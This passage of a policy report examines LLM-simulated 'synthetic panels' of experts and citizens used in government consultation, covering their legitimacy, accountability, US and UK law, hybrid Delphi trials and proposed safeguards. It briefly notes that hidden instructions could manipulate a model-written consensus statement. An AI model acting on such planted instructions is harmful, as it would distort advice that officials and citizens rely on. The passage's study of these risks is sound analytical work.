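Producing these responses didn't require a language model, though some news reports attributed them to AI bots. They consisted only of ticked boxes, with no written comments. They were easy to catch because they arrived in bursts from a few internet addresses, with answers in a pattern that a person couldn't have produced using the online form. A language model could now write 90,000 different comments in the voices of worried shopkeepers and former smokers, and a local council with no specialist staff might not notice.

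The genuine responses weren't a fair sample either. Only 248 of the 27,025 individuals who replied (just under 1%) were aged 13 to 17, although that age group makes up nearly 6% of the population and the consultation was partly about youth vaping. The lifetime tobacco ban would apply only to people who were then 14 or younger, and at most 45 of those who gave their age were that young.

Organised campaigns can distort consultations without bots. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports a University of Melbourne study which found that 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation contained wording from a template. The tobacco and vaping industry was behind the campaign that supplied the template.

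These failures weaken the case for using open consultations to measure public opinion. They do little to strengthen the case for simulation, because a government that wants to know what the public thinks can survey a random sample of real people, as South Korea did. A survey of teenagers would also have filled the worst gap in the vaping consultation.

Real responses can also be checked in ways that simulated ones can't. The health department could trace the fake responses to their source. It also required everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and when it decided the policy, it disregarded the views of the 307 who declared links. A simulated vape user has no links to declare, but the model may have learned how vape users talk from text that included the Australian template, and an official would have no way to find and remove that text.

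### What only the people affected can report

Better models may close some of the gaps in the Korean study, but any simulation will still lack two kinds of information.

Simulated stakeholders can miss how people have changed their minds since the model's training. Fintan Smith, a former YouGov researcher who co-founded a polling company, told Key that a simulation could miss anything novel. His example was a general election in which the party leaders put on chicken costumes and run around Westminster hitting people. A model would have no past reactions to learn from. The same problem arises with more ordinary events, such as a hospital scandal or a sudden rise in energy bills. People may react as they did last time, or they may have lost patience.

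Nash says his simulation can take in new social and economic data every day. Such data can show that bills in a town rose by 20%, but not whether its residents blame the government, the energy companies or a war. A designer could add a recent poll on that question to the briefing, but someone would have had to ask real people first. Singapore's Echo has the same limit, since its personas draw on past focus groups, which can't show what the next one would bring up.

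People also know things about their own lives that they have never written down. Suppose a council plans to move a bus stop 150 metres along a road. A woman who uses a walking frame knows that the pavement there floods every winter, and that the driver on the early route won't wait. No report or website mentions either fact. If she answers a consultation, the council learns both, and she gains a claim to have them taken into account, which a forecast of her opinion wouldn't give her.

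Simulating a passenger with a walking frame might well help a council identify a good question, such as whether the pavement floods. To answer it, the council would then have to ask someone who walks there.

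## Is the advice legitimate, and who answers for it?

Most objections to synthetic panels so far concern accuracy, and better models may resolve them. To see what would remain, suppose a health department has to decide who gets a scarce vaccine first, and a synthetic panel writes, word for word, the report that a real committee would have written. The department saves three months and a good deal of money. If it still loses something by not convening the committee, a better base model won't fix that.

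### Three reasons to accept a decision

A decision is legitimate when people have reason to accept it, even if they dislike it, because of who made it and how. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, divided legitimacy into two kinds. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they or their representatives had a say in it, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it solves their problem. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt of Boston University added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the procedure between input and output. People may accept a decision because whoever made it worked openly and fairly and can account for it.

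If only results matter, the vaccine report is no worse for being written by a model. It may even be better, because getting advice three months earlier can save lives. Similarly, most people don't care whether a person or a computer produced a weather forecast, as long as it is right.

An election is different because voters give the winner permission to govern, which a prediction can't do. Even if a polling company could predict every vote exactly, hardly anyone would want to cancel the election.

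People judge vaccine advice partly by its accuracy, as they would a forecast, and partly by how it was produced, as they would an election result. In February 2021 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advised the UK government to keep vaccinating by age instead of giving teachers and police officers priority, which angered teaching unions. A teacher who cared only about results would have had the same reason to accept this advice from a model, since age predicted the danger from Covid-19 far better than occupation did. A more suspicious teacher would have wanted to know whether ministers had influenced the advice and how the committee responded to the unions' case. The committee's members could answer those questions, but nobody is responsible for a model's text in the same way, even if the wording is identical.

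### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed experiments in which language models summarise people's views, combine them into joint statements, predict how individuals would judge new proposals, or lead discussions. They assessed these uses against six values:

- **Equality:** every citizen has an equal right to contribute to decisions about state power.
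- **Authorisation:** citizens give officials their power and hold them to account for how they use it.
- **Participation:** taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.
- **Conciliation:** opponents find compromises, and the losers have a clear reason to accept defeat.
- **Transformation:** people change their views through contact with those who disagree.
- **Collective intelligence:** a group pools its knowledge and makes better decisions.

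Software that predicts a person's views and stands in for them is the closest of these uses to a synthetic stakeholder. Lazar and Manuali set aside whether it works. They accept that it might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running.

Lazar and Manuali still see losses, starting with citizens who delegate politics to software and so don't develop the habits of citizenship. Even if a designer lets the software change the preferences people gave it earlier over several rounds, the people themselves won't have changed them by meeting an opponent. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that simulated citizens would think as differently from one another as real ones do.

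Lazar and Manuali's most important objection is that a procedure for settling conflicts between interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and language models can't currently meet that standard. Anyone, including the losing side, can understand a majority vote and check the count. But when a language model writes a consensus statement, another run might produce a different one, nobody can trace how the model weighed each person's view, and an outsider could have manipulated it with hidden instructions.

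This objection affects some synthetic panels more than others. The losing side can at least recalculate the ranking in the German energy study, but it has nothing to check in RAND's loop.

The argument also has less force against panels that only advise. Citizens don't have an equal right to sit on a committee of glaciologists, so concerns about equality and participation hardly apply to a simulated committee. Those concerns matter a great deal when the personas represent the people a policy affects. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to help citizens find information and debate among themselves.

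### Speaking for people who are absent

In *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), the media scholar W. Russell Neuman calls synthetic representation "technocratic ventriloquism" when it gives people neither a voice nor anyone to hold to account. The government supplies the words, and the community appears to speak them. Neuman argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government that owes a community a consultation can't meet that obligation by asking a model what the community would say.

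Neuman objects to using synthetic personas to replace people, but not to the technology itself. He investigates whether a model trained on many viewpoints could reason about justice more impartially than a person can, and he thinks well-tested personas could help officials anticipate objections.

His charge holds even if the prediction is perfect, because people do more in a consultation than reveal their opinions. They bargain, change their demands, and choose who speaks for them. They can also refuse to take part. An Indigenous community may boycott a consultation on a dam because joining it would imply that the government has the right to build the dam, but a model asked for the community's view would still produce one.

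Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish between a community that others observe and model and one whose knowledge and priorities shape the process. They object to simulations that draw on a community's experience without its consent or any benefit to it. They would give the people affected the results in plain language, an account of what the model can't capture, and a formal chance to contest the interpretation before anyone bases a recommendation on it. The simulation would then no longer replace consultation, because real people would make the final decision about what it meant.

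*The Deliberative Deficit* goes further and concludes that simulated democratic deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind", because language models neither start with nor develop the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation useful. This criticism depends on how models behave and might not apply to a more varied model, whereas Neuman's point about standing would apply to any model, however good.

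### Most expert advice was never democratic

Supporters of synthetic panels can reasonably reply that voters don't choose human advisers either. Ministers or officials appoint the members of a vaccine committee, most citizens couldn't name one of them, and people follow the committee's advice because they believe its members know about vaccines. If that knowledge justifies the advice, the same knowledge from a cheaper source should justify it equally well. An elected minister makes the decision either way. Insisting on human experts would then protect their status and harm patients who have to wait.

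This reply largely answers the objection from participation for expert panels, but much less so for simulated publics. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* found that simulated publics are still too inaccurate to replace real ones. Even a perfectly accurate simulated public would lack standing.

One weakness of this reply is that nobody could know the synthetic report matched the real one word for word without also convening the real committee. Officials usually have to judge advice before its results are in, so they look at who gave it, what interests those people had, and whether critics were heard. A fair procedure is therefore partly evidence of a good result.

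A long record of accurate answers could replace some of that evidence. A synthetic panel that forecast inflation every quarter would build such a record within a few years, but one that advised on pension reform would not, because a country attempts such a reform perhaps once in a generation. The argument from results is strongest for questions that come up often and have checkable answers.

### What a real expert can be made to answer for

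Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Members of an expert committee put their names to its report and declare their financial interests. A parliamentary committee can question them, and their colleagues can criticise them in print.

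Human experts can also resign in protest. In November 2020, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the evidence for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, by a wide margin. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. Congress investigated, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug. A synthetic panel could have voted the same way, but officials who disliked the result could have deleted it, and nobody would have resigned.

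According to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, the Justice Department counts members of federal advisory committees as public officials under a foreign-agents law that makes it a crime for them to act for certain foreign interests. The law has no equivalent rule for the base model behind a synthetic panel, even though an agency or its contractor could use one developed abroad.

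The standard of accountability for human experts is not especially high. Experts seldom suffer for bad advice, a committee member can avoid blame by pointing to the consensus, and Delphi panellists are anonymous. A government that simulates experts mostly loses the chance to question someone who understands the subject and is free to disagree.

### Who could answer for a synthetic panel?

Four people or organisations could answer for part of a synthetic panel's advice.

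| Who | What they can explain | What they can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Why the government accepted the advice | How the panel arrived at it |
| Official | The question, personas, briefing and number of runs | Whether the panel's expert claims are right |
| Contractor | How the software works and how the company tested it | Whether it suits a question the company never saw |
| Model maker | How it trained the base model | Why someone wrote these personas and this question |

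Members of parliament might ask why people with asthma come after people with diabetes in the vaccine queue. The minister could refer them to the panel, the official could show them the prompt, the contractor could confirm that the software ran as designed, and the model maker could point to its terms of use. OpenAI, for example, has told customers in its terms not to treat a model's output as a substitute for professional advice. All four answers would be true, but none would explain the order of the queue. A lung specialist on a real committee could explain it in two minutes.

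When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Members of parliament could question the model itself, but its answer might differ from one run to the next, and Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated experts' written reasons explained little about their estimates.

Officials may struggle to fill the gap. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern even deliberation in which AI assists real people. A department that can't question a contractor's software is unlikely to give parliament a good account of it.

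### "The panel advised"

Politicians have long used advisers to share the blame. Christopher Hood, an Oxford political scientist, describes in *The Blame Game* (2011) how they delegate unpopular decisions so that the blame falls on someone else. But a human adviser can contradict a minister who misuses the advice.

Software can't be held responsible for the advice it gives, as England's exam results showed in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled A-level exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades. The model lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had recommended, and after protests the government went back to the teachers' grades. People had designed the algorithm, and ministers had set its aim of keeping grades from rising, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The head of Ofqual resigned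 and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary stayed in office for another year.

A synthetic panel would make this kind of excuse easier than blaming an algorithm, which at least tells the public that a machine was involved. A minister who says "the expert panel advised it" suggests that doctors or economists considered the question. The minister is then relying on the reputation of a profession whose members never saw the advice and so have no reason to object to it.

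Synthetic panels could instead make ministers more accountable than some human committees do. Ministers who consult a real committee can blame it for their decisions, but if everyone regarded a synthetic panel as a tool, like a spreadsheet, the minister who used it would have to take full responsibility. This depends on ministers describing the panel as software even when calling it a panel of experts would help them.

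### Five scientists and a federal judge

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how the government takes outside advice. Congress passed it partly to stop the spread of wasteful committees, as the Justice Department's brief in *Cheney v. U.S. District Court* explains. The Act requires committees to have fairly balanced membership, announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make their records available.

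In spring 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, invited five researchers who question mainstream climate science to write a report. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) names them as John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Their Climate Working Group met in secret at least 18 times.

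Officials wanted the report to update the science relevant to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which much of US climate policy is based. In an email on 19 April 2025, an Energy Department appointee told the group that this was its "exact charge". An email five days later said that the EPA would wait for the group's work and use it. In July the EPA proposed to repeal the finding and cited the report 22 times. These details come from the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026). The organisation was a plaintiff and chose which emails to highlight, but the government had handed them over.

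The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. The government argued that the working group was exempt because officials had assembled it only to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected this argument in his *Order* (Young, 2025) of 17 September. He wrote that the exemption suits loose, changing gatherings, such as a 1970s White House programme that brought in new people every two weeks. The working group had fixed members and produced a report that advised the government to weigh both the risks and the benefits of carbon dioxide. Young wrote that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

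By then the government had disbanded the group and was arguing that this ended the matter. In December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim against the Energy Department, and Young ordered the release of the records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*).

On 30 January 2026, Judge Young ruled that the Department of Energy's climate working group had been an advisory committee and that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". According to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*, the violations were biased membership, closed meetings and missing public records. Young ruled this way because the government had offered no argument against the allegations, so the ruling does not establish what a balanced panel of climate scientists would look like.

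The plaintiffs won only part of what they sought. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025) records that Young considered the harm repaired once the government released the records, and that he dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence against it. He also refused to stop the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online.

Even so, the public learned who wrote the report, what officials had asked for and when the authors met. More than 85 scientists published a 459-page rebuttal. Unlike a persona, the five authors could also set a condition before they started. They required that nobody in the government edit their work, and they reported that officials had complied.

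### Would the Act cover a panel with no people on it?

The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) defines an advisory committee as "any committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force, or other similar group" that the government establishes or uses to obtain advice. No court appears to have decided whether a group of personas fits this definition.

One can reasonably argue that it does, because the list includes "panel" and the definition depends on why the government set up the group. Five personas based on the five climate scientists could give the Energy Department similar advice for the same purpose, and the public would have just as much reason to want the records.

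The argument that the Act doesn't cover synthetic panels is probably stronger. The government's rules for applying the Act, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), define a member as "an individual" who serves by appointment or invitation, and a meeting as a gathering of members. American courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system can't be an inventor because patent law requires inventors to be individuals. Federal agencies also run economic and climate models every day without treating them as committees.

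The rules don't settle the question. In 1989 the Supreme Court declined to defer to the version then in force on what counts as an advisory committee, according to a legal opinion from the Federal Housing Finance Board (1994), a former US regulator. But the Act's purpose also suggests that committee members are meant to be human. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) describes the committees' practical job as helping experts and affected parties exchange ideas and make recommendations, and a synthetic panel includes neither group.

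The government could also invoke the Act's exemption for committees "composed wholly" of federal officers or employees. Fletcher, in *Cheney v. United States District Court*, notes that the Act doesn't define "composed." If an Energy Department employee wrote the personas and ran the model, the department could argue that the only person involved was a federal employee.

If the Act doesn't apply, an energy secretary could write five personas, give them the same charge as the Climate Working Group, and have a report the same day. The law would not require public notice, balanced membership, open meetings or minutes. Journalists could still request the prompts under freedom of information law, but the government can withhold some of its internal deliberations. It tried to do so in the climate case, and Young granted only part of the plaintiffs' request for those records. Where the Act does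 apply, agencies can't make people file a freedom of information request to see the committee records it covers.

The rules could encourage agencies to use synthetic panels. Before an agency sets up a committee on its own authority, it must show that it can't get the advice from a "more cost-effective and less burdensome source". An official who would rather not convene outside experts could cite a synthetic panel, which costs a few dollars, as that source.

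Bringing personas under the Act would not ensure balanced panels, because courts have found it hard to enforce balance even among people. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), an appeals court refused to review whether trade committees were fairly balanced because the law gave it no meaningful standard to apply. A judge would find it no easier to decide how many personas should represent each school of thought, and that number can change the advice.

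Adding real experts could bring a panel back under the Act. If an agency invited three outside professors to discuss a synthetic report and agree on recommendations, they would be advising as a group. The rules would not treat them as a committee if the agency asked each of them separately for a personal opinion.

### Can a simulated respondent satisfy a duty to consult?

In the UK, the clearest legal test concerns consultation with the public, and simulated respondents do badly on all four of its requirements. The High Court set these out in 1985, in a case about Brent council's plans for its schools in London. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after the claimant.

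| What the public body must do | What happens if a model responds |
|---|---|
| Consult while it can still change the proposal | Officials can ask the model as early as they like, but the people affected can't influence the plan |
| Give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently | The model can read a long briefing, but the people affected learn nothing |
| Allow enough time for a response | The model needs only minutes, but the people affected get no time at all |
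| Consider the responses conscientiously before deciding | Officials can study every answer with care, but nobody has responded |

A council could use the model properly in every respect and still not have consulted anyone. The Supreme Court explained why that matters in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). Haringey council in London had asked residents about cutting council tax support for poorer households. The court ruled the consultation unlawful because the council's documents implied that there was no alternative, when it could have raised council tax, used its reserves or cut other services.

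Lord Wilson gave three reasons for requiring fair consultation: it leads to better decisions, it avoids the sense of injustice people would otherwise feel, and it reflects the democratic principle at the heart of society. These are close to Scharpf and Schmidt's categories of results, procedure and participation. A simulation can help improve decisions. For example, a simulated resident might have warned Haringey that its documents left out the alternatives. But a simulation can't make real residents feel that the council listened to them if the council consulted only the simulation.

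Using a synthetic panel before a real consultation carries its own legal risks. If officials settle on the plan the panel recommends, the real consultation may come too late to change it. If officials use the panel's findings to justify the plan, residents may also need to see those findings to respond intelligently.

A public body has a duty to consult when a statute requires it, when the body has promised to consult or has an established practice of doing so, or, exceptionally, when failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. The High Court set out these conditions in 2014, when it rejected a claim by distant relatives of Richard III that the justice secretary should have consulted the public before allowing the king's remains to be reburied in Leicester. A body that chooses to consult without being obliged to must still do it properly, as the Court of Appeal held in the *Coughlan*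 case of 1999. A council that calls its synthetic panel "a consultation" may therefore take on duties that the panel can't fulfil.

American law imposes a similar duty for most new regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must publish its proposal and give "interested persons" a chance to submit data, views or arguments. The Act's definition of a person covers individuals and organisations, so a simulated persona does not qualify. Courts also expect agencies to answer significant comments and to disclose the technical basis of a rule. An agency could use simulated commenters to improve a draft before publishing it, but it would still have to invite and consider real comments. If it relied on the panel's estimates, it would probably have to publish those too.

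### Advice that no one has a duty to seek

Much of the advice governments receive falls outside all these laws. A minister can phone a friend, read a think tank's pamphlet or ask a civil servant to argue the other side. The four men writing a policy overnight in Downing Street had no duty to consult at that stage, so they would not have broken one by asking a synthetic panel for objections.

The law still places some limits on the use of informal advice. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to find the information relevant to a decision. A health secretary might fail that test by closing a hospital based on a synthetic panel's guess at how many patients used it, when the hospital had the figures.

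A council can harmlessly use a synthetic panel's printout to prepare questions for a meeting with residents. But if it has a duty to consult them and cancels the meeting because it thinks it already knows from the printout what they would say, it breaks the law, even if the printout was right.

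## Which uses and safeguards answer the objections?

The objections apply in full only when a synthetic panel replaces real people. It can also help prepare questions for a real panel, join one as an extra member, or criticise real experts' finished recommendation. In those roles, people still give the advice and can answer for it.

Suppose a transport ministry is considering cutting the urban speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour and plans to consult six real experts. The table compares the roles simulated experts could play.

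| Role | What people still do | Objections it escapes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing questions | Choose the questions, make every estimate and write the advice | Inaccurate estimates, false agreement, nobody to answer for the advice | The experts discuss only what the model thought of |
| Adding a simulated member | Make their own estimates and sign the report | Nobody to answer for the advice | The experts move towards the model's answer |
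| Testing a finished recommendation | Agree on the advice before they see any simulated criticism | False agreement, nobody to answer for the advice | Officials take a lack of objections as approval |
| Replacing the panel | Write the prompts and make the final decision | None | Everything above, plus caricature and a lack of standing |

Preparing questions is the safest role for a synthetic panel because a bad suggestion does almost no harm. A simulated bus operator might ask whether slower buses would need more drivers to keep to the timetable. Real experts can answer the useful questions, and an official can delete the rest. The students who used *The Empty Chair* worked in roughly this way. To keep the model from setting the agenda, the ministry could ask the experts for their own questions first.

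A model can also help a meeting without simulating a participant. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of people chose between candidates, and some groups had a model as facilitator. Information spread best when the model addressed the whole group. In half of those groups, at least two people learned all of the best candidate's outstanding qualities. When the model helped members individually, less information spread, but the groups were better at using what they knew to choose correctly. An organiser may therefore have to decide whether a meeting's problem is sharing information or using it.

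A model seems better at ranking people's reactions to a finished recommendation than at measuring them. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* that used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but the predicted effects were about twice as large. If the ministry tested two announcements of the new speed limit, a model might correctly pick the one that annoys drivers less but exaggerate the difference. Combined forecasts from the model and humans were more accurate than either alone, which favours adding a model to a human panel over replacing the panel.

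A test that finds no problems is hard to interpret. The ministry could check how well the simulated critics detect faults by planting ten known ones in a copy of the recommendation, such as a wrong crash figure or a missing exemption for ambulances. If the critics find only four, then finding none in the real version is weak evidence that it is sound.

### Six experts and a model

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) reports the most detailed trial of a mixed panel. A human facilitator chose the sources that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could use. The model and the experts then answered the same questionnaire in a single round, rating each statement from 1 to 5 and giving reasons. The consensus came from the human experts alone, and the facilitator compared the model's answers with it.

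The trial had three phases:

1. Gemini tried to reproduce 40 conclusions from six published expert statements and guidelines, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain. It fully matched 38 and partly matched two.
2. Six sleep specialists and Gemini rated 20 statements about insomnia. Gemini was on the same side as the majority on 19.
3. Two panels, each with six senior experts, rated 143 statements about endurance running and 159 about strength training. Gemini differed from the experts on four of the strength statements.

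Two problems make the first result less certain. The paper's discussion section gives a different figure, 84% of 32 items, without explaining the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out after all six publications, so its training data could have included their conclusions, even though its instructions limited it to earlier sources.

The disagreements are more informative. The specialists gave a newer class of sleeping pill mixed ratings because they worried about long-term safety and limits on prescribing, while Gemini fully endorsed the pills based on short-term evidence. Across the insomnia statements, the specialists gave reasons based on experience, practicality and how treatment should change over time, but Gemini never did. In the speed-limit example, a model like this could cite the research on speed and deaths but might not mention that the police have nobody free to enforce the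 new limit.

The human panels reached consensus on 132 of the 143 running statements and, by the paper's count, on all 159 strength statements. But 94 of those 159 were "conditional consensus", where the experts' ratings varied and the facilitator judged that their reasons were compatible under stated conditions. Conditional consensus keeps detail that an average would lose, but it relies heavily on the facilitator, who also judged how well Gemini agreed with the experts. Google makes Gemini, funded the study and employed both authors. No panel did the same work without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much the model helped.

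### A "straw man" expert

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework is a method for getting experts' judgments about uncertain quantities. Experts read the same file of evidence and privately write down a plausible range and a best estimate. They then discuss their differences and agree on a set of probabilities that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.

In summer 2025, a researcher tested whether a language model could act as a "straw man" in this process, meaning an extra expert whose answers the others could compare with their own or argue against. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered two questions five times each: how long the largest living giant squid is, and how far UK deaths would fall if fine-particle air pollution met World Health Organization guidelines. The models were told to use only the evidence file.

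All ten models gave coherent first answers with reasons. Their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. When asked to check their answers, about half of the models sometimes changed a number to one that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. One also regularly wrote more than 20,000 words, about five times as many as most of the others and far too many for experts to read during a meeting.

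The trial had no human panel for comparison, so its results don't show whether a spread of six metres is normal among marine biologists, or whether a straw man improves a real panel's judgement.

The main danger is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. Suppose the ministry's six experts would estimate that the lower speed limit cuts serious injuries by 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the model estimates 40%.

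| What the organiser does | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model out | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Counts the model as a seventh member | 22.9% | 10% to 40% |
| Shows the model's estimate first, then averages only the humans, who each move a quarter of the way towards it | 25% | 17.5% to 32.5% |

The model has the most influence when it has no vote but the experts see its estimate before giving their own. Their estimates move towards the model's, so they also appear to agree more than they otherwise would. The organiser can avoid this by collecting the experts' estimates before revealing the model's, and can then report the estimates from before and after.

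Adding many simulated members to a panel probably won't help. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave 348 people advice from AI panels of different sizes. People made better decisions with a small panel than with a single AI adviser, but larger panels didn't help further. In some tasks, people found the advice more useful when the advisers seemed human, which is a reason to give a simulated member a plain label instead of a name and a face.

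### A model that edits but doesn't vote

Between Delphi rounds, someone usually rewrites the statements that the panel didn't agree on. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) had a model do this for half of a real panel. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups, who rated 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the group agreed with it.

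| | Human editors | AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1 | 20 | 13 |
| Revised | 8 | 15 |
| Passed in round 2 | 26 | 24 |

The final totals aren't the fairest comparison because the AI group began with more failures. Of the statements that needed revision, the human editors brought six out of eight over the threshold (75%) and the AI brought 11 out of 15 (73%), which is effectively a tie with so few statements.

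Two researchers checked every AI revision and could change it, so the result applies to the model and the researchers working together. Nello and colleagues conclude that the method substantially reduces manual work, but they didn't measure time or cost. A higher pass rate can also come from vaguer wording. If "regulators must require ten years of safety data" becomes "regulators should consider long-term safety", more people will agree, but the panel's advice will be less specific.

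### Eight safeguards

The mixed designs depend on people checking the model. A ministry that uses a synthetic panel in any role can add safeguards against particular faults.

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the personas, briefing and prompts | Hidden choices about seats and framing | Some researchers do it, but its effect on advice is untested |
| Fix the panel and question before seeing results | Changing the set-up until the answer suits | Proposed |
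| Report every run | Publishing only the convenient answer | Proposed |
| Vary the panel composition and base model | Advice that depends on one seat or one model's leanings | Partly tested: both can change the output |
| Report the first-round spread | Simulated experts who agree too easily | Partly tested: a better warning than the final spread |
| Let members of each school correct their persona | Caricature and outdated views | Proposed |
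| Label the output as simulated | Readers who think real people gave the answers | A professional rule in US polling, but its effect is untested |
| Name a responsible official | Nobody to answer for the advice | Proposed |

Studies have partly tested some of the safeguards and shown that they can reveal a fault, but didn't measure whether officials then made better decisions.

An official can fix the panel in advance and still vary it by planning the variations too. Three base models, four ways of dividing the seats and five runs of each combination make 60 runs. At $1.69 a run, the price of Lorenz and Fritz's malware panel on GPT-5.1, they would cost about $100. The official could then report, for example, that 41 of the 60 panels supported the lower limit and that most of the others gave extra seats to one school. Someone outside the department should keep the log.

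The spread of first-round answers matters because models agree so readily. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* repeated a human study about the future of AI in pathology, using three older models at different randomness settings. Every combination of model and setting reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the human experts had. A report that gave only the final answers would make the pathologists look confused and the models well informed.

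Experts' corrections to the personas need limits, because a market economist, for example, could use them to make that school's persona more persuasive than the others. The ministry could accept only corrections of fact or emphasis that cite the school's own work, and publish the persona before and after each correction. If two members of a school want opposite corrections, the panel probably needs two personas for that school.

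The ministry would need to name a specialist as well as an official, because the official can't vouch for the panel's claims about road safety. The specialist must have checked those claims and be willing to defend them.

### What existing rules cover

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, has the clearest rule on labels. The code, which members amended in June, counts only human beings as participants. Members may not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. They must also explain how they generated any simulated answers and report how many responses came from people.

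Banning the word "poll" for simulated results is a stronger safeguard than requiring a footnote, because a newspaper can drop the footnote but must still name the result. Governments could similarly ban "expert panel" and "consultation" as names for simulations. AAPOR's code covers research on opinions and other human characteristics, but it doesn't bind a minister who repeats a figure. The Pew Research Center goes further and doesn't simulate public opinion at all, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

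The most developed guidance on when to use simulations is for political parties. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, ask first what a focus group is for. If a party wants to learn how people form political views by talking to one another, they say it needs real people, however low the stakes. If it wants to compare options, the answer depends on the risk and on how closely the simulation is tied to data about real voters:

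- For internal brainstorming, personas that a model has invented are acceptable.
- For decisions with limited and fairly reversible effects, the simulation should draw on data from real people, and people should help correct it.
- For high-stakes decisions, such as paid advertising, a simulation may suggest what to test next, but the party needs evidence from real people before it acts.

Claudio Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that decisions such as whether to join a political alliance shouldn't rest on simulated voters. By the same logic, a ministry could use invented personas to find questions about the speed limit but not to set the limit. Novelli and colleagues also recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, that someone inside the party have the power to demand a real focus group, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses.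 They illustrate these rules with an imaginary election campaign and haven't tested them in a real one.

In the same report, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University warns that if political leaders get their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, they may change what people think. The rules don't address this problem. She also points out that human focus groups never represented the public well, because they left out the poor and the rich and included too many educated middle-class people.

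Think tanks have begun to write their own disclosure rules for AI. On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) describes an AI researcher launched by iNNOV8, a think tank in Sulaymaniyah, Iraq. iNNOV8 labels the system's papers as AI-generated and human-supervised, and has promised to publish its methods and, where possible, its prompts. The system's first paper divides work into three zones. In the first, AI may do mechanical tasks. In the second, it may contribute more, with closer supervision and disclosure. In the third, which includes participatory research, in-person meetings and arguments about values, it shouldn't replace people. A synthetic panel that stands in for stakeholders belongs in the third zone.

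On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026), a view from China, recommends logging the key steps of AI-assisted research and dividing responsibility between the researchers, the project leader and the institution. Measures issued by China's government in March 2025 require labels on AI-generated content in general, but don't cover how to choose or test a panel.

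Governments appear to have published no guidance specifically on synthetic panels. The UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* asks public bodies to be transparent about projects that use AI and points them to a standard for publishing records of algorithmic tools. A department could use such a record to publish a panel's personas and base model, but the framework doesn't specify how many runs to report or when the department must ask real people instead.

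### How a supplement becomes a substitute

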